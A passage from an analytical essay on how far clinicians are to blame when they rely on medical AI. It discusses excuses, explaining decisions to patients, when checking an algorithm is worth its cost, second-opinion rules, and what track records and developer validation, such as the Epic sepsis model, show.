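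Anna's suspicion about the patch is not such a doubt. She and the algorithm often disagree, and it is usually right when they do, so an ordinary disagreement is not a sign that it is malfunctioning. She would have reason to suspect a malfunction if it had started rating every scan normal.

Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that the principle normally applies between people, who have duties to one another, whereas an algorithm has none. This seems less of a problem because Anna's confidence is really in the people who built, tested and maintain the algorithm, and they do have duties of care.

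### Can she give the patient reasons?

The patient whose cancer Anna missed can ask why she was sent home. Gardner thinks philosophers of responsibility, including Hart, have paid too much attention to blame and too little to questions like this. He distinguishes "basic responsibility", the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, from "consequential responsibility", bearing the consequences of wrongdoing, such as punishment or a duty to make amends.

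Suppose someone pushes a man, who falls against a third person and knocks her over. If he couldn't have prevented it, he has nothing to justify, because the collision wasn't something he did. A radiologist who says "the algorithm cleared you" describes herself as if she had been pushed. Unlike the man, Anna had reasons for what she did and can state them.

Gardner agrees with Duff that people who offer an excuse accept that they have to answer for what they did. So Anna can be fully answerable for the decision and still have a complete excuse.

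A good answer to her patient should show that the doctor was justified in using the system's output. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts two views of when a doctor may use the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests we require of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the system produced that particular output.

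Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, but her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate. Holm thinks this isn't enough when a doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, because the patient can't weigh a recommendation if nobody can tell her what supports it.

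London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the ideal of expertise behind this demand, which is that experts can justify a recommendation using the causes and principles of their field. London replies that medicine often falls short of this ideal and still helps patients, as the lithium example showed. London also warns that theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes made it harder to find out whether it does, "with disastrous effects".

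Verdicchio and Perin think that relying on an opaque system differs from prescribing a drug without knowing how it works. A doctor prescribing such a drug can usually still guide the patient through the available options and the evidence for each, whereas an opaque system replaces human reasoning without usefully explaining its own.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate two questions a patient might ask: why the algorithm produced its output, and why her doctor acted on it. Anna can't answer the first question, but she has a good answer to the second. The algorithm reads scans like this one more accurately than she does, and when only she suspects cancer, about 3 women in 1,000 turn out to have it. The patient can understand this answer and challenge it, for example by asking whether anyone tested the algorithm on women her age.

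In the breast cancer case, the doctor's answer to the second question is much weaker because she can't say how much the patient would gain from losing both breasts instead of one. She could give much of the missing answer if the system also reported the chance that the cancer would return after each operation, even if nobody could say how it calculated those chances. But an explanation might also reveal that the system had relied on outdated information. If it had recommended the larger operation because the patient's file listed an inherited gene variant, the patient might know that a later test had ruled it out.

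Holm accepts that validation alone can sometimes justify deferring to an algorithm, and argues that explanations are needed for shared decision-making. Reading a mammogram is not usually a shared decision, since patients aren't asked whether a patch looks suspicious. So Anna's case is much closer to the ones where Holm thinks validation can be enough.

Explanations can also mislead. Holm discusses heat maps, which show which parts of an image mattered most to an algorithm but not why they mattered. A doctor is then likely to assume that the algorithm noticed what she would have noticed. Critics add that explanations produced after the fact may not reflect how the system reached its output. Holm replies that simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, can explain things without being fully accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that approximate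 explanations can help doctors justify decisions they made with AI.

Other critics worry that more explainable systems may be less accurate, and that preferring them could therefore be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends such systems against this charge. For a doctor who has to answer to a patient, a plausible but false explanation may be worse than none, because she would be giving the patient a reason that had nothing to do with the output.

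Good records can help a professional without revealing how an algorithm works internally. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, a system that records the evidence available at each stage of a case and the probability it assigns to each option. A reviewer could use the record to go through a missed diagnosis step by step, as doctors do in hospital meetings about deaths and complications. Its developers have tested it only on past cases, so they don't yet know how doctors would use it.

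A doctor who can't give her patient an adequate answer has wronged the patient, whether or not things turn out well. If a surgeon removes both of a woman's breasts on a system's advice and can't tell her why, the woman has grounds for complaint even if the cancer never returns. Anna, by contrast, can fully answer her patient's questions even though she missed the cancer.

### What a recommendation leaves undecided

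A doctor can't decide what to do from a prediction alone, even a perfectly accurate one. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who might refuse a treatment because it would stop her doing something she loves or because her religion forbids it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues make a similar point using three questions from Pellegrino that a doctor has to answer: what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done about it, and what should be done. Diagnostic tests help with the first question and AI now helps with the second, but answering the third requires a person who can take the patient's values into account.

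The same point limited how far Dr. Parker should defer to PE-TER, which weighed clots against bleeding in its own way. It also shows that doctors remain responsible for an important part of every treatment decision, and it helps us see which harms they are to blame for.

Suppose Hannah is a violinist with cancer. An algorithm predicts that one drug offers a slightly better chance of survival than another but may leave her fingers permanently numb. If her doctor prescribes that drug without asking what matters to her, and she survives but can no longer play, the doctor is to blame, even though the algorithm's predictions were correct.

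Suppose the doctor does ask, and Hannah chooses the second drug because the algorithm's figures suggest she would give up very little. The algorithm had been well tested on patients like her, but the figures turn out to be wrong and her cancer returns. The doctor was responsible for helping Hannah choose and did it well. The mistake was in the predictions, which the doctor had good reason to rely on. So doctors aren't to blame for false figures just because they have to bring in the patient's values.

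The decision about values doesn't always belong to the individual doctor either. Whether a 0.3% risk of cancer is low enough to send a woman home depends on how we weigh a missed cancer against hundreds of unnecessary tests. A screening programme may decide this once for all its radiologists. If it sets the threshold too high, the people who chose it are more to blame for the missed cancers than Anna, who applied it, unless she could see that it was clearly unsafe.

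### Relying is also a choice

A defender of full responsibility can accept all this and reply that Anna chose to give the algorithm's reading more weight than her own, so its mistake didn't simply happen to her. Sparrow and Hatherley likewise treat relying on an AI as a decision that can be reasonable or unreasonable.

The reply correctly explains why Beth is at fault for relying on an algorithm she knew nothing about, even though it happened to be good. But just because Anna could be at fault for relying on the algorithm doesn't mean she is.

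Doctors choose to rely on other people's work all the time. A general practitioner (GP) who adjusts a patient's medicine after a blood test relies on the laboratory. If a well-run laboratory makes a rare mistake and the patient is harmed, the GP is less to blame than one who used a laboratory she knew to be careless. Both GPs chose to rely on a laboratory, so how much each is to blame must also depend on what she knew when she made that choice.

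A professional who overrides an algorithm also relies on something, as Dana relied on her own eyes. If choosing what to rely on makes a professional responsible, she is responsible whether she follows the algorithm or overrides it.

Thinking of reliance as a choice also shows where a doctor can be at fault. Anna forms a view of how good the algorithm is, and that view guides how she reads thousands of scans. If she formed it carelessly, she would be at fault even in the cases where the algorithm was right and no patient ever found out. Blaming doctors equally for every bad outcome would miss this fault, because it would punish a careful radiologist for her few missed cancers and overlook a careless one whose patients had all been lucky.

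Finally, the choice may not have been entirely hers. Some authors in the review by Schuitmaker and colleagues think responsibility should depend on how much control a person has over the consequences, so developers, other professionals or the health system could bear some of it. Others think it is unfair to expect doctors to take responsibility for AI without training them to use it. A few deny that a doctor could be legally responsible at all when an opaque system contributed to the harm.

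The last of these views goes too far if we apply it to blame. Anna can't see inside the algorithm, but she can find out how often it is right and decide whether that is good enough. The emphasis on control is more plausible. Omeljančiuk and colleagues believe strongly that doctors' accountability can't pass to a machine, but they write that a clinician who can't decline an AI recommendation "cannot sensibly be held accountable for its consequences".

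That is true of blame for the harm itself, but a doctor without the power to override the algorithm may still be responsible in other ways. Suppose a hospital required its radiologists to accept every "normal" reading. A radiologist there could hardly be to blame for a single missed cancer that she had no power to prevent. But if she noticed that the algorithm had begun missing obvious tumours after the hospital bought a new scanner, she would be at fault if she didn't report it.

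## How much checking does a professional owe?

Beth was at fault because she followed an algorithm without finding out how accurate it was. She needed to find that out only once. But even a radiologist who knows the algorithm is good has to decide, for each scan, whether to look at a patch again, compare it with older images or ask a colleague before she sends the patient home. She would lose most of the time the algorithm saves her if she did all this for every scan, but she would let through mistakes she could have caught if she never did it.

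### When is a check worth making?

Suppose a professional is about to follow a recommendation. Let *e* be the probability that it is wrong, and *H* the harm if it is wrong and she doesn't notice. A check catches a share *d* of errors, so on average it prevents *e* × *d* × *H* of harm. But a check can also mislead her. If the recommendation is right, which has probability 1 − *e*, there is a chance *f* that the check leads her to overturn it, and this does harm *K*. Checking also has a cost *c*, which is mostly time she could have spent on other patients. So she should check if

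*e* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K* > *c*

Suppose a check takes a few minutes, and count that lost time as 20 units of harm. An uncaught error is 500 times as bad (*H* = 10,000), and overturning a right answer is 100 times as bad (*K* = 2,000). The check catches half of all errors and overturns one right answer in 200 (*d* = 50%, *f* = 0.5%). The table shows the result for four error rates.

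| Error rate | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit before cost | Worth 20 units? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 9.8 | 90.2 | Yes |
| 1% | 50 | 9.9 | 40.1 | Yes |
| 0.6% | 30 | 9.9 | 20.1 | Roughly breaks even |
| 0.2% | 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 | No |

At an error rate of 0.2%, she would have no reason to check even if checking took no time or effort. In 10,000 recommendations, she would catch 10 of the 20 errors but overturn about 50 right answers, so checking would prevent no more harm than it caused.

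She can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking. If the error rate is 1% and a first check finds nothing wrong, the chance that the recommendation is wrong falls to about 0.5%. That is below the break-even rate, so she doesn't owe a second check of the same kind.

The relevant error rate is the one for this recommendation, given everything the professional knows. At the screening clinic in the earlier example, about 1 in 1,900 of the algorithm's "normal" readings is a missed cancer. Among those where the radiologist suspects cancer, the figure is about 0.3%, nearly six times as high. That still wouldn't justify a check with the numbers in the table, but it would if a missed cancer were more than 1,000 times as bad as losing a few minutes, which seems likely. So before Anna cleared her patient, she should have looked at the suspicious patch again or pulled up the older scans,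 and her excuse is complete only if she did. If she, like the algorithm, had seen nothing suspicious, a missed cancer would have to be about 32,000 times as bad as the lost minutes to justify the same check.

A patient could reasonably object to her doctor weighing her cancer against a few minutes of work if the doctor only wanted to go home early. But those minutes usually come from time for other patients. Checking also carries some risk for the patient herself, and makes her no safer if the algorithm is accurate enough.

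Some checks are much easier to justify. A lawyer can take a minute or two to look up a case that an AI has cited, and the search will catch almost any invented case without casting doubt on real ones. So the lawyers courts have sanctioned for not checking AI citations had little excuse.

### Rarely checking a reliable machine

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki argued that people who rarely check a reliable machine are at fault only if they check it less often than is optimal. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". People who stop checking a reliable machine look complacent when it finally fails, but the fault may be in the design of the system.

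The example with a 0.2% error rate supports them. A professional who rightly never checks will let through 20 errors in 10,000 recommendations. Each person harmed can truthfully say that a check might have caught the error, but it doesn't follow that the professional should have checked.

Taken literally, the formula implies that if the scans look alike, she should check all of them or none, rather than one in fifty. Occasional checks still make sense because they can reveal that the error rate has changed.

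An algorithm's reliability may matter less when a professional has to monitor it while it runs. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models people in a flight simulator who had several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best strategy for looking at the automated task was the same however reliable the automation was. This may be because a failure can begin at any moment and has to be noticed quickly, whereas a radiologist reviews a finished reading.

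### How often do professionals catch the errors?

The assumption that a check catches half of all errors may be generous. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 didn't address the errors adequately, so they caught roughly a quarter to a third of them. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

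The physicians in that simulation had no answer of their own to compare with the draft. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

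Those figures compare physicians with and without CORA. The published counts also let us compare the physicians' final answers with CORA's, which shows how well they checked it. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians got 31 of these right, so they caught about a third of its errors. But they also got 67 of the 644 decisions wrong where CORA was right. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time.

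If we treat their final decisions as checks, *d* is about 34% and *f* is about 10%, which is twenty times its value in the worked example. With the example's other figures unchanged, checking would break even at an error rate of about 6% instead of 0.6%. Physicians might overturn fewer right answers if they knew a system was almost always right, and answering exam-style questions differs from treating patients. Even so, someone who checks badly can owe less checking than someone who checks well, though she may also owe it to her patients to get better at checking.

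Chanda and colleagues also found that looking at the evidence could make physicians' decisions worse. When physicians had the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and wrong answers that seem well supported may be harder to recognise. But a physician who opens a citation, finds a passage that seems to fit and moves on may feel that she has checked the answer when she has only become more confident in it.

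Clinicians who reject an AI's answer are often wrong too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians reading ear images disagreed with the AI 499 times. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 32%. Professors were right more often when they rejected it than junior residents were (11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48), but they were still wrong in most of these cases.

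Wrong suggestions mislead people much more in some experiments than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a well-known older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a much smaller effect in radiography. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

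Some of the AI errors that doctors accept are errors they would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors talked to simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if not. The difference could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But the 39% shows that doctors can reach the same wrong answer as an AI without seeing it. A doctor who checks such an answer against her own judgment will probably confirm it.

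### Does disagreement call for a second doctor?

One way around this problem is the "rule of disagreement" that Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, she has to get a second opinion from another physician. If the AI confirms her diagnosis, she can go ahead.

Kempt and Nagel derive the rule from a view about what disagreement between experts requires. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons, and one may persuade the other. The physician in charge can't do this with an AI system, because it doesn't provide reasons of the right kind or respond to hers. Yet she can't ignore it. She has to justify her decision whether or not she follows it, and Kempt and Nagel think only another physician can help her settle the matter responsibly.

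Kempt and Nagel offer the analogy of a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we wouldn't allow her to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems wrong if he was known to be right far more often than she is. His death doesn't make his diagnosis any less likely to be correct, and she can take responsibility for relying on it. She would do well to consult someone else if there is time, because a third view might improve the decision.

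The checking formula justifies the rule better. Disagreement is easy to detect, and it means the recommendation is more likely than usual to be wrong. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate algorithm and an 85% accurate radiologist, the algorithm is wrong in 23% of the cases where they disagree but only 0.9% of the cases where they agree, provided their errors are independent. A hospital with few radiologists should therefore have them spend most of their checking time on disagreements. Kempt and Nagel mention that in German breast screening, a second expert already checks the first one's diagnosis. Under their rule, an algorithm could do the second check, and a second person would be needed only when it disagreed with the first expert.

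But the rule does nothing about mistakes that the doctor and the algorithm share. In the version of the example with more shared errors, these make up 3.2% of the cases where they agree. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn of this danger of false confirmation in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, a response to Kempt and Nagel.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule. A person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The test used existing data from ten sets of judgments, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. On average, the rule was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide with the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

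Surprisingly, the second person was not especially good at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice and decided for themselves kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right, those people accepted its correction only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with it 71% of the time. Since the AI was right more often than not, the rule prevented more errors than it caused, mainly by stopping people from wrongly overriding the AI.

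This makes the rule a better safeguard for Dana than for Anna. Dana trusted her own eyes over an accurate flag, and a colleague might well have agreed with the algorithm. A colleague might also have agreed with the algorithm in Anna's case, but she was already following it.

A second opinion can still affect how much blame the doctor in charge deserves. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel point out that if a colleague's mistaken opinion leads her to change her mind, the misdiagnosis can't reasonably be blamed on her alone. They also worry that doctors will look at the AI's diagnosis first and then work backwards to one that matches. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the agreement would not be evidence that the diagnosis is right. They suggest systems that respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

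Pozzi and colleagues object that there may be no time for a second opinion. Treatment for a pulmonary embolism works only if the patient gets it promptly, so waiting for another doctor could do harm. In the formula, this harm counts against checking. If a clot could kill the patient within the hour, the harm may outweigh any benefit of checking, and the doctor should act on the best information she has.

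The objection is weaker in Pozzi and colleagues' own case of Dr. Parker. Her patient is stable, and she wants to monitor rather than start treatment, so she could probably phone a colleague in the meantime. They also point out that the colleague might recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, which would leave her with more disagreement than before. That is a problem for a rule meant to break ties, but the delay could have been justified if the third option turned out to be better. A hospital could reasonably require second opinions for disputed screening scans, which can usually wait, and let doctors decide whether to seek them in an emergency.

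### When no check at the bedside would have caught the error

Suppose a software update makes the mammogram algorithm miss a faint pattern that is an early sign of cancer. Radiologists can't see the pattern either, and nothing in the patients' histories suggests cancer. A radiologist would catch none of these errors however carefully she checked the scans, so *d* is zero and checking takes time and has no benefit. She isn't to blame for skipping a check that she had no reason to make and that would have found nothing.

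Regulators still often rely on such checks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a BMJ article, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This assumes that busy clinicians can look after their patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex systems. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the practice shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. Abulibdeh and colleagues add, in a June 2026 viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), that under time pressure such reviews often become cursory approvals.

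In an example from the BMJ article, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and potentially harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Either way, she has more work because of the tool, and its developer bears none of the risk.

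The measurements support Toro-Tobon and colleagues' conclusion. If physicians catch only a third of a system's errors, the rest will reach patients. Their review can still be useful, but a hospital would be unwise to treat it as proof that the system is safe.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues make a related argument about fairness in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They say the standard arrangement risks reducing a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving her legally accountable for the decision, so that she absorbs liability for recommendations she could neither properly understand nor control. They think this could also worsen the distress clinicians feel when a patient is harmed, and make them less able to respond to what the patient wants, which is what they do best. If liability is meant to encourage care, it works badly here, because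 the radiologist who couldn't have seen the faint pattern can't become more careful about it.

### Is she responsible for her working conditions?

Someone could accept all this and reply that she should never have let herself get into a position where her checks were useless. Van den Hoven's account of responsibility supports this reply. In a 1998 paper that Rooksby discusses, he argues that anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility" to make sure that conditions allow her to do it without causing harm. Depending on a system she can't question is at best a partial excuse, because she was also responsible for the conditions that made her dependent. Van den Hoven applies the idea to IT professionals as well as users.

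The idea is plausible for conditions within a person's control. Rooksby's example is a man who has to feed his dog and takes a bus every Saturday to get the meat. He should keep Saturdays free and find out which bus to take. She calls these internal responsibilities because they concern his own abilities and plans. Similarly, a radiologist has to learn to use the software and shouldn't read scans when she is too tired to concentrate.

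Rooksby thinks van den Hoven asks too much when he extends the duty to other people and to the computer system. An ordinary user can't find programming errors that the designers missed. She could hire an expert to inspect the system, but she couldn't judge the expert's work, and it would be pointless for every employee to commission a separate inspection. She also may not be able to tell whether a piece of information came from the computer or from a person. A junior employee could then be responsible for making sure that her bosses hadn't given her false information.

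Rooksby therefore assigns these wider duties to the organisation first. People who share a task are jointly responsible for making sure that everyone can do their part safely, and they can delegate the checking to a supervisor or an outside assessor. An individual user doesn't need to inspect a system that someone else has properly inspected. Rooksby admits that this may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster.

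However, a radiologist who knows that nobody is monitoring the algorithm can't excuse herself by saying that nobody gave her the job. She doesn't have to run the tests, but she should tell someone that they aren't being done. Rooksby allows for this, noting that people who work under pressure usually have quieter hours in which to think about how the system behaves, and that they can report anything odd. She wants organisations to give them extra time for this, better training and safe ways to complain, such as an internal ombudsman.

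The organisation also has much more to gain from checking than any single doctor. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 mammograms a year, and there is a one in ten chance that a hidden fault will raise the algorithm's error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The fault would cause 40 extra errors and, at 10,000 units each, 400,000 units of harm. An audit that found the fault before it did any damage would therefore be worth up to 40,000 units, equal to the burden of 2,000 bedside checks. The audit could also find patterns that no radiologist would notice in a single scan, for example by comparing the algorithm's readings with the cancers that doctors later discovered.

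### What do the developers owe?

A check by the company that made the algorithm can cover even more patients. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that developers who set out to influence clinical decisions take on a duty of care towards the patients, as clinicians do. In their view, people are responsible for a harm if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. Nobody forces a company to sell medical software, and any company can foresee that its system will sometimes make mistakes and that clinicians will sometimes act on them. Clinicians may have less freedom, because a hospital, an insurer and the patient may all expect them to use the system.

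A company might try to pass on this responsibility by warning users that its product makes mistakes and that they must check the results. Smith and colleagues think such a warning can't fulfill all of the company's duty. The company is telling the clinician that the system can detect things she can't, and that she must notice when it is wrong. If the system's reasoning is opaque, she may have no way to do this.

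Smith and colleagues give the example of a system, never used on patients, that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because a smaller share of them had died in the data it learned from. But those asthma patients had survived only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the system to decide who could go home, it might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. Smith and colleagues think a doctor should have recognized the mistake, but that a tired doctor on a busy winter ward might well have missed it. They would hold the doctor and the developer jointly responsible.

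This error was easier to spot than the faint pattern on the mammogram. Asthma is in the patient's notes, and any doctor knows that it makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a brief check would probably have caught the error. The developer could also have caught it before any patient was at risk, by asking doctors whether the asthma pattern made sense.

Smith and colleagues go too far if they mean that a developer is to blame for every error it could foresee. Drug companies can foresee that some patients will have bad reactions, and they aren't at fault if they have tested the drug properly and described the risks. Foreseeing a harm creates a duty to take reasonable precautions. Smith and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a developer that takes steps against foreseeable risks may protect itself from liability. They prefer a system of shared responsibility that compensates patients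 and prevents further harm, without looking for one person to blame.

### Who should check what?

A sensible way to divide the work is to give each check to whoever can do it most effectively, with the least effort, and can act on the result. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar division. National bodies can test whether a product works at all, hospitals can test whether it works in their own setting, and the clinician can judge whether it is being used safely for the patient in front of her.

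The professional is best placed to check what depends on the particular patient. She should ask whether the algorithm was designed for patients like this one and whether she knows something important that it wasn't given, such as a lump or an old scar. She should look again when its answer surprises her, unless the stakes are too low or the delay too dangerous. She also has to report it when the algorithm behaves strangely, even if she can't explain why. But she doesn't have to repeat its work on every case or find faults that she has no way to detect.

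The hospital should test the algorithm on its own patients, monitor it after updates and arrange second opinions where they are worth the cost. Its decisions also determine whether the professional's checks can succeed. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which lists what clinicians need for their oversight to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, the authority to challenge them and the ability to intervene in practice. The radiologist who gets 20 seconds per scan doesn't have time to assess the outputs.

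Developers have to find faults caused by the data or the code, test the system on the kinds of patients it is meant for, and tell hospitals how often it is wrong and on which cases. They should also warn hospitals when an update might change these figures. Hospitals and radiologists need this information to work out which checks are worth making.

If one party fails to do its part, the others may have to do more. A radiologist who learns that her hospital has never tested the algorithm can no longer assume that its error rate is low. Until someone tests it, she should check more of its readings herself or, where she can, stop relying on it.

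## How does the algorithm's track record change the answer?

Anna has an excuse only if she knew that the algorithm was more accurate than she was. She might have learned this from the developer's brochure, a large trial, or her own use of the algorithm on a few dozen patients, but these aren't equally good evidence. A track record excuses her only if it covers enough cases, those cases are like the one in front of her, and the algorithm still works as well as it did then.

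### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a clinician has used an algorithm on 40 patients and it was right every time. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of 40 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 7%. So she can't confidently rule out an error rate as high as 7%. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit: if an algorithm makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*.) After 3,000 cases without an error, the bound is 0.1%.

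Whether 40 cases are enough depends partly on how good the clinician is. An upper bound of 7% on the algorithm's error rate is good evidence that it does better than a clinician who is wrong about 15% of such patients, but not that it does better than one who is wrong about 3%.

How much a track record shows also depends on which cases it includes. At the screening clinic, where 1 in 100 women has cancer, 40 scans will probably include no cancers. We can measure how often the algorithm misses cancers only from the women who have cancer. Among 3,000 women, about 30 would have it, and an algorithm that found all 30 might still miss up to 10% of cancers.

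Clinicians often don't learn that an algorithm was wrong, because a cancer missed at screening may only be diagnosed years later. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, addressed this by using old scans with more than three years of follow-up. Of 45,602 women screened at two London centres, 723 turned out to have cancer, and screening had found only 352 of these cancers. Some of the others may not have been visible yet. But a radiologist who counted only the cancers found at screening would not know how many she and the algorithm had both missed.

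### Were they cases like this one?

Suppose an algorithm is right for 97% of patients overall, but for only 70% of those in a group that makes up 5% of the total. It is right for 98.4% of the others. Among 10,000 patients it makes about 300 mistakes, and half of them are in this group of 500. A clinician who is right 85% of the time would make 75 mistakes in the group instead of 150. If her errors and the algorithm's are independent, she is right in 71% of their disagreements about patients in this group, so she should override it. With other patients, the algorithm is right in 92% of their disagreements.

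If she follows the algorithm with one of the 500 and the patient is harmed, her excuse depends on whether she could have known about the problem. The excuse is good if the developer published only the 97% figure, but poor if the instructions warned her about this group. But she can't justify an override just by saying that such groups might exist, because every patient belongs to many groups and the algorithm does better than she does in most of them.

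Something similar happened with a real system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested it on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The difference between complex and simpler cases was clear, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the system did worse than doctors in the complex ones.

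Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians complex cases for which five experts had rated the possible treatments. Without AI, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI system's recommendation would have lowered this to 31.8%. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the difference from unaided physicians could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. So doctors may be able to benefit from seeing a system's recommendations even if they would do worse by always following them.

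Collecting enough cases to test every group is hard. Even in Warren and colleagues' study, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The AI seemed to do worse on scans from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of its training images, but that subgroup had only 35 cancers. Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS breast screening programme. A radiologist who uses a Siemens machine should ask for more evidence, but she doesn't yet have good grounds for routinely overriding the AI.

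An algorithm can also be more reliable on some scans than others, and may be able to indicate which. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of more than 40,000 mammography exams in which the AI decided only the cases where it was confident and radiologists read the rest. This would have reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of women recalled or cancers found.

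### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool built into widely used medical records software, before outsiders had properly evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the area under the curve, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

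University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the figures differed. The developer had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model could score well by predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when given only data recorded before patients received tests or treatment.

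A doctor in 2019 who was reassured when the model raised no alert for a patient with sepsis had some excuse. Her hospital had chosen the model, the developer had reported good results, and she couldn't have run the Michigan study herself. But she needed to know whether the model would catch sepsis that she had missed, and the developer's figures didn't show that. The model's popularity didn't show it either, because hundreds of hospitals can adopt a tool without any of them testing it. The hospital had less excuse, because it had the patient records it needed to test the model.

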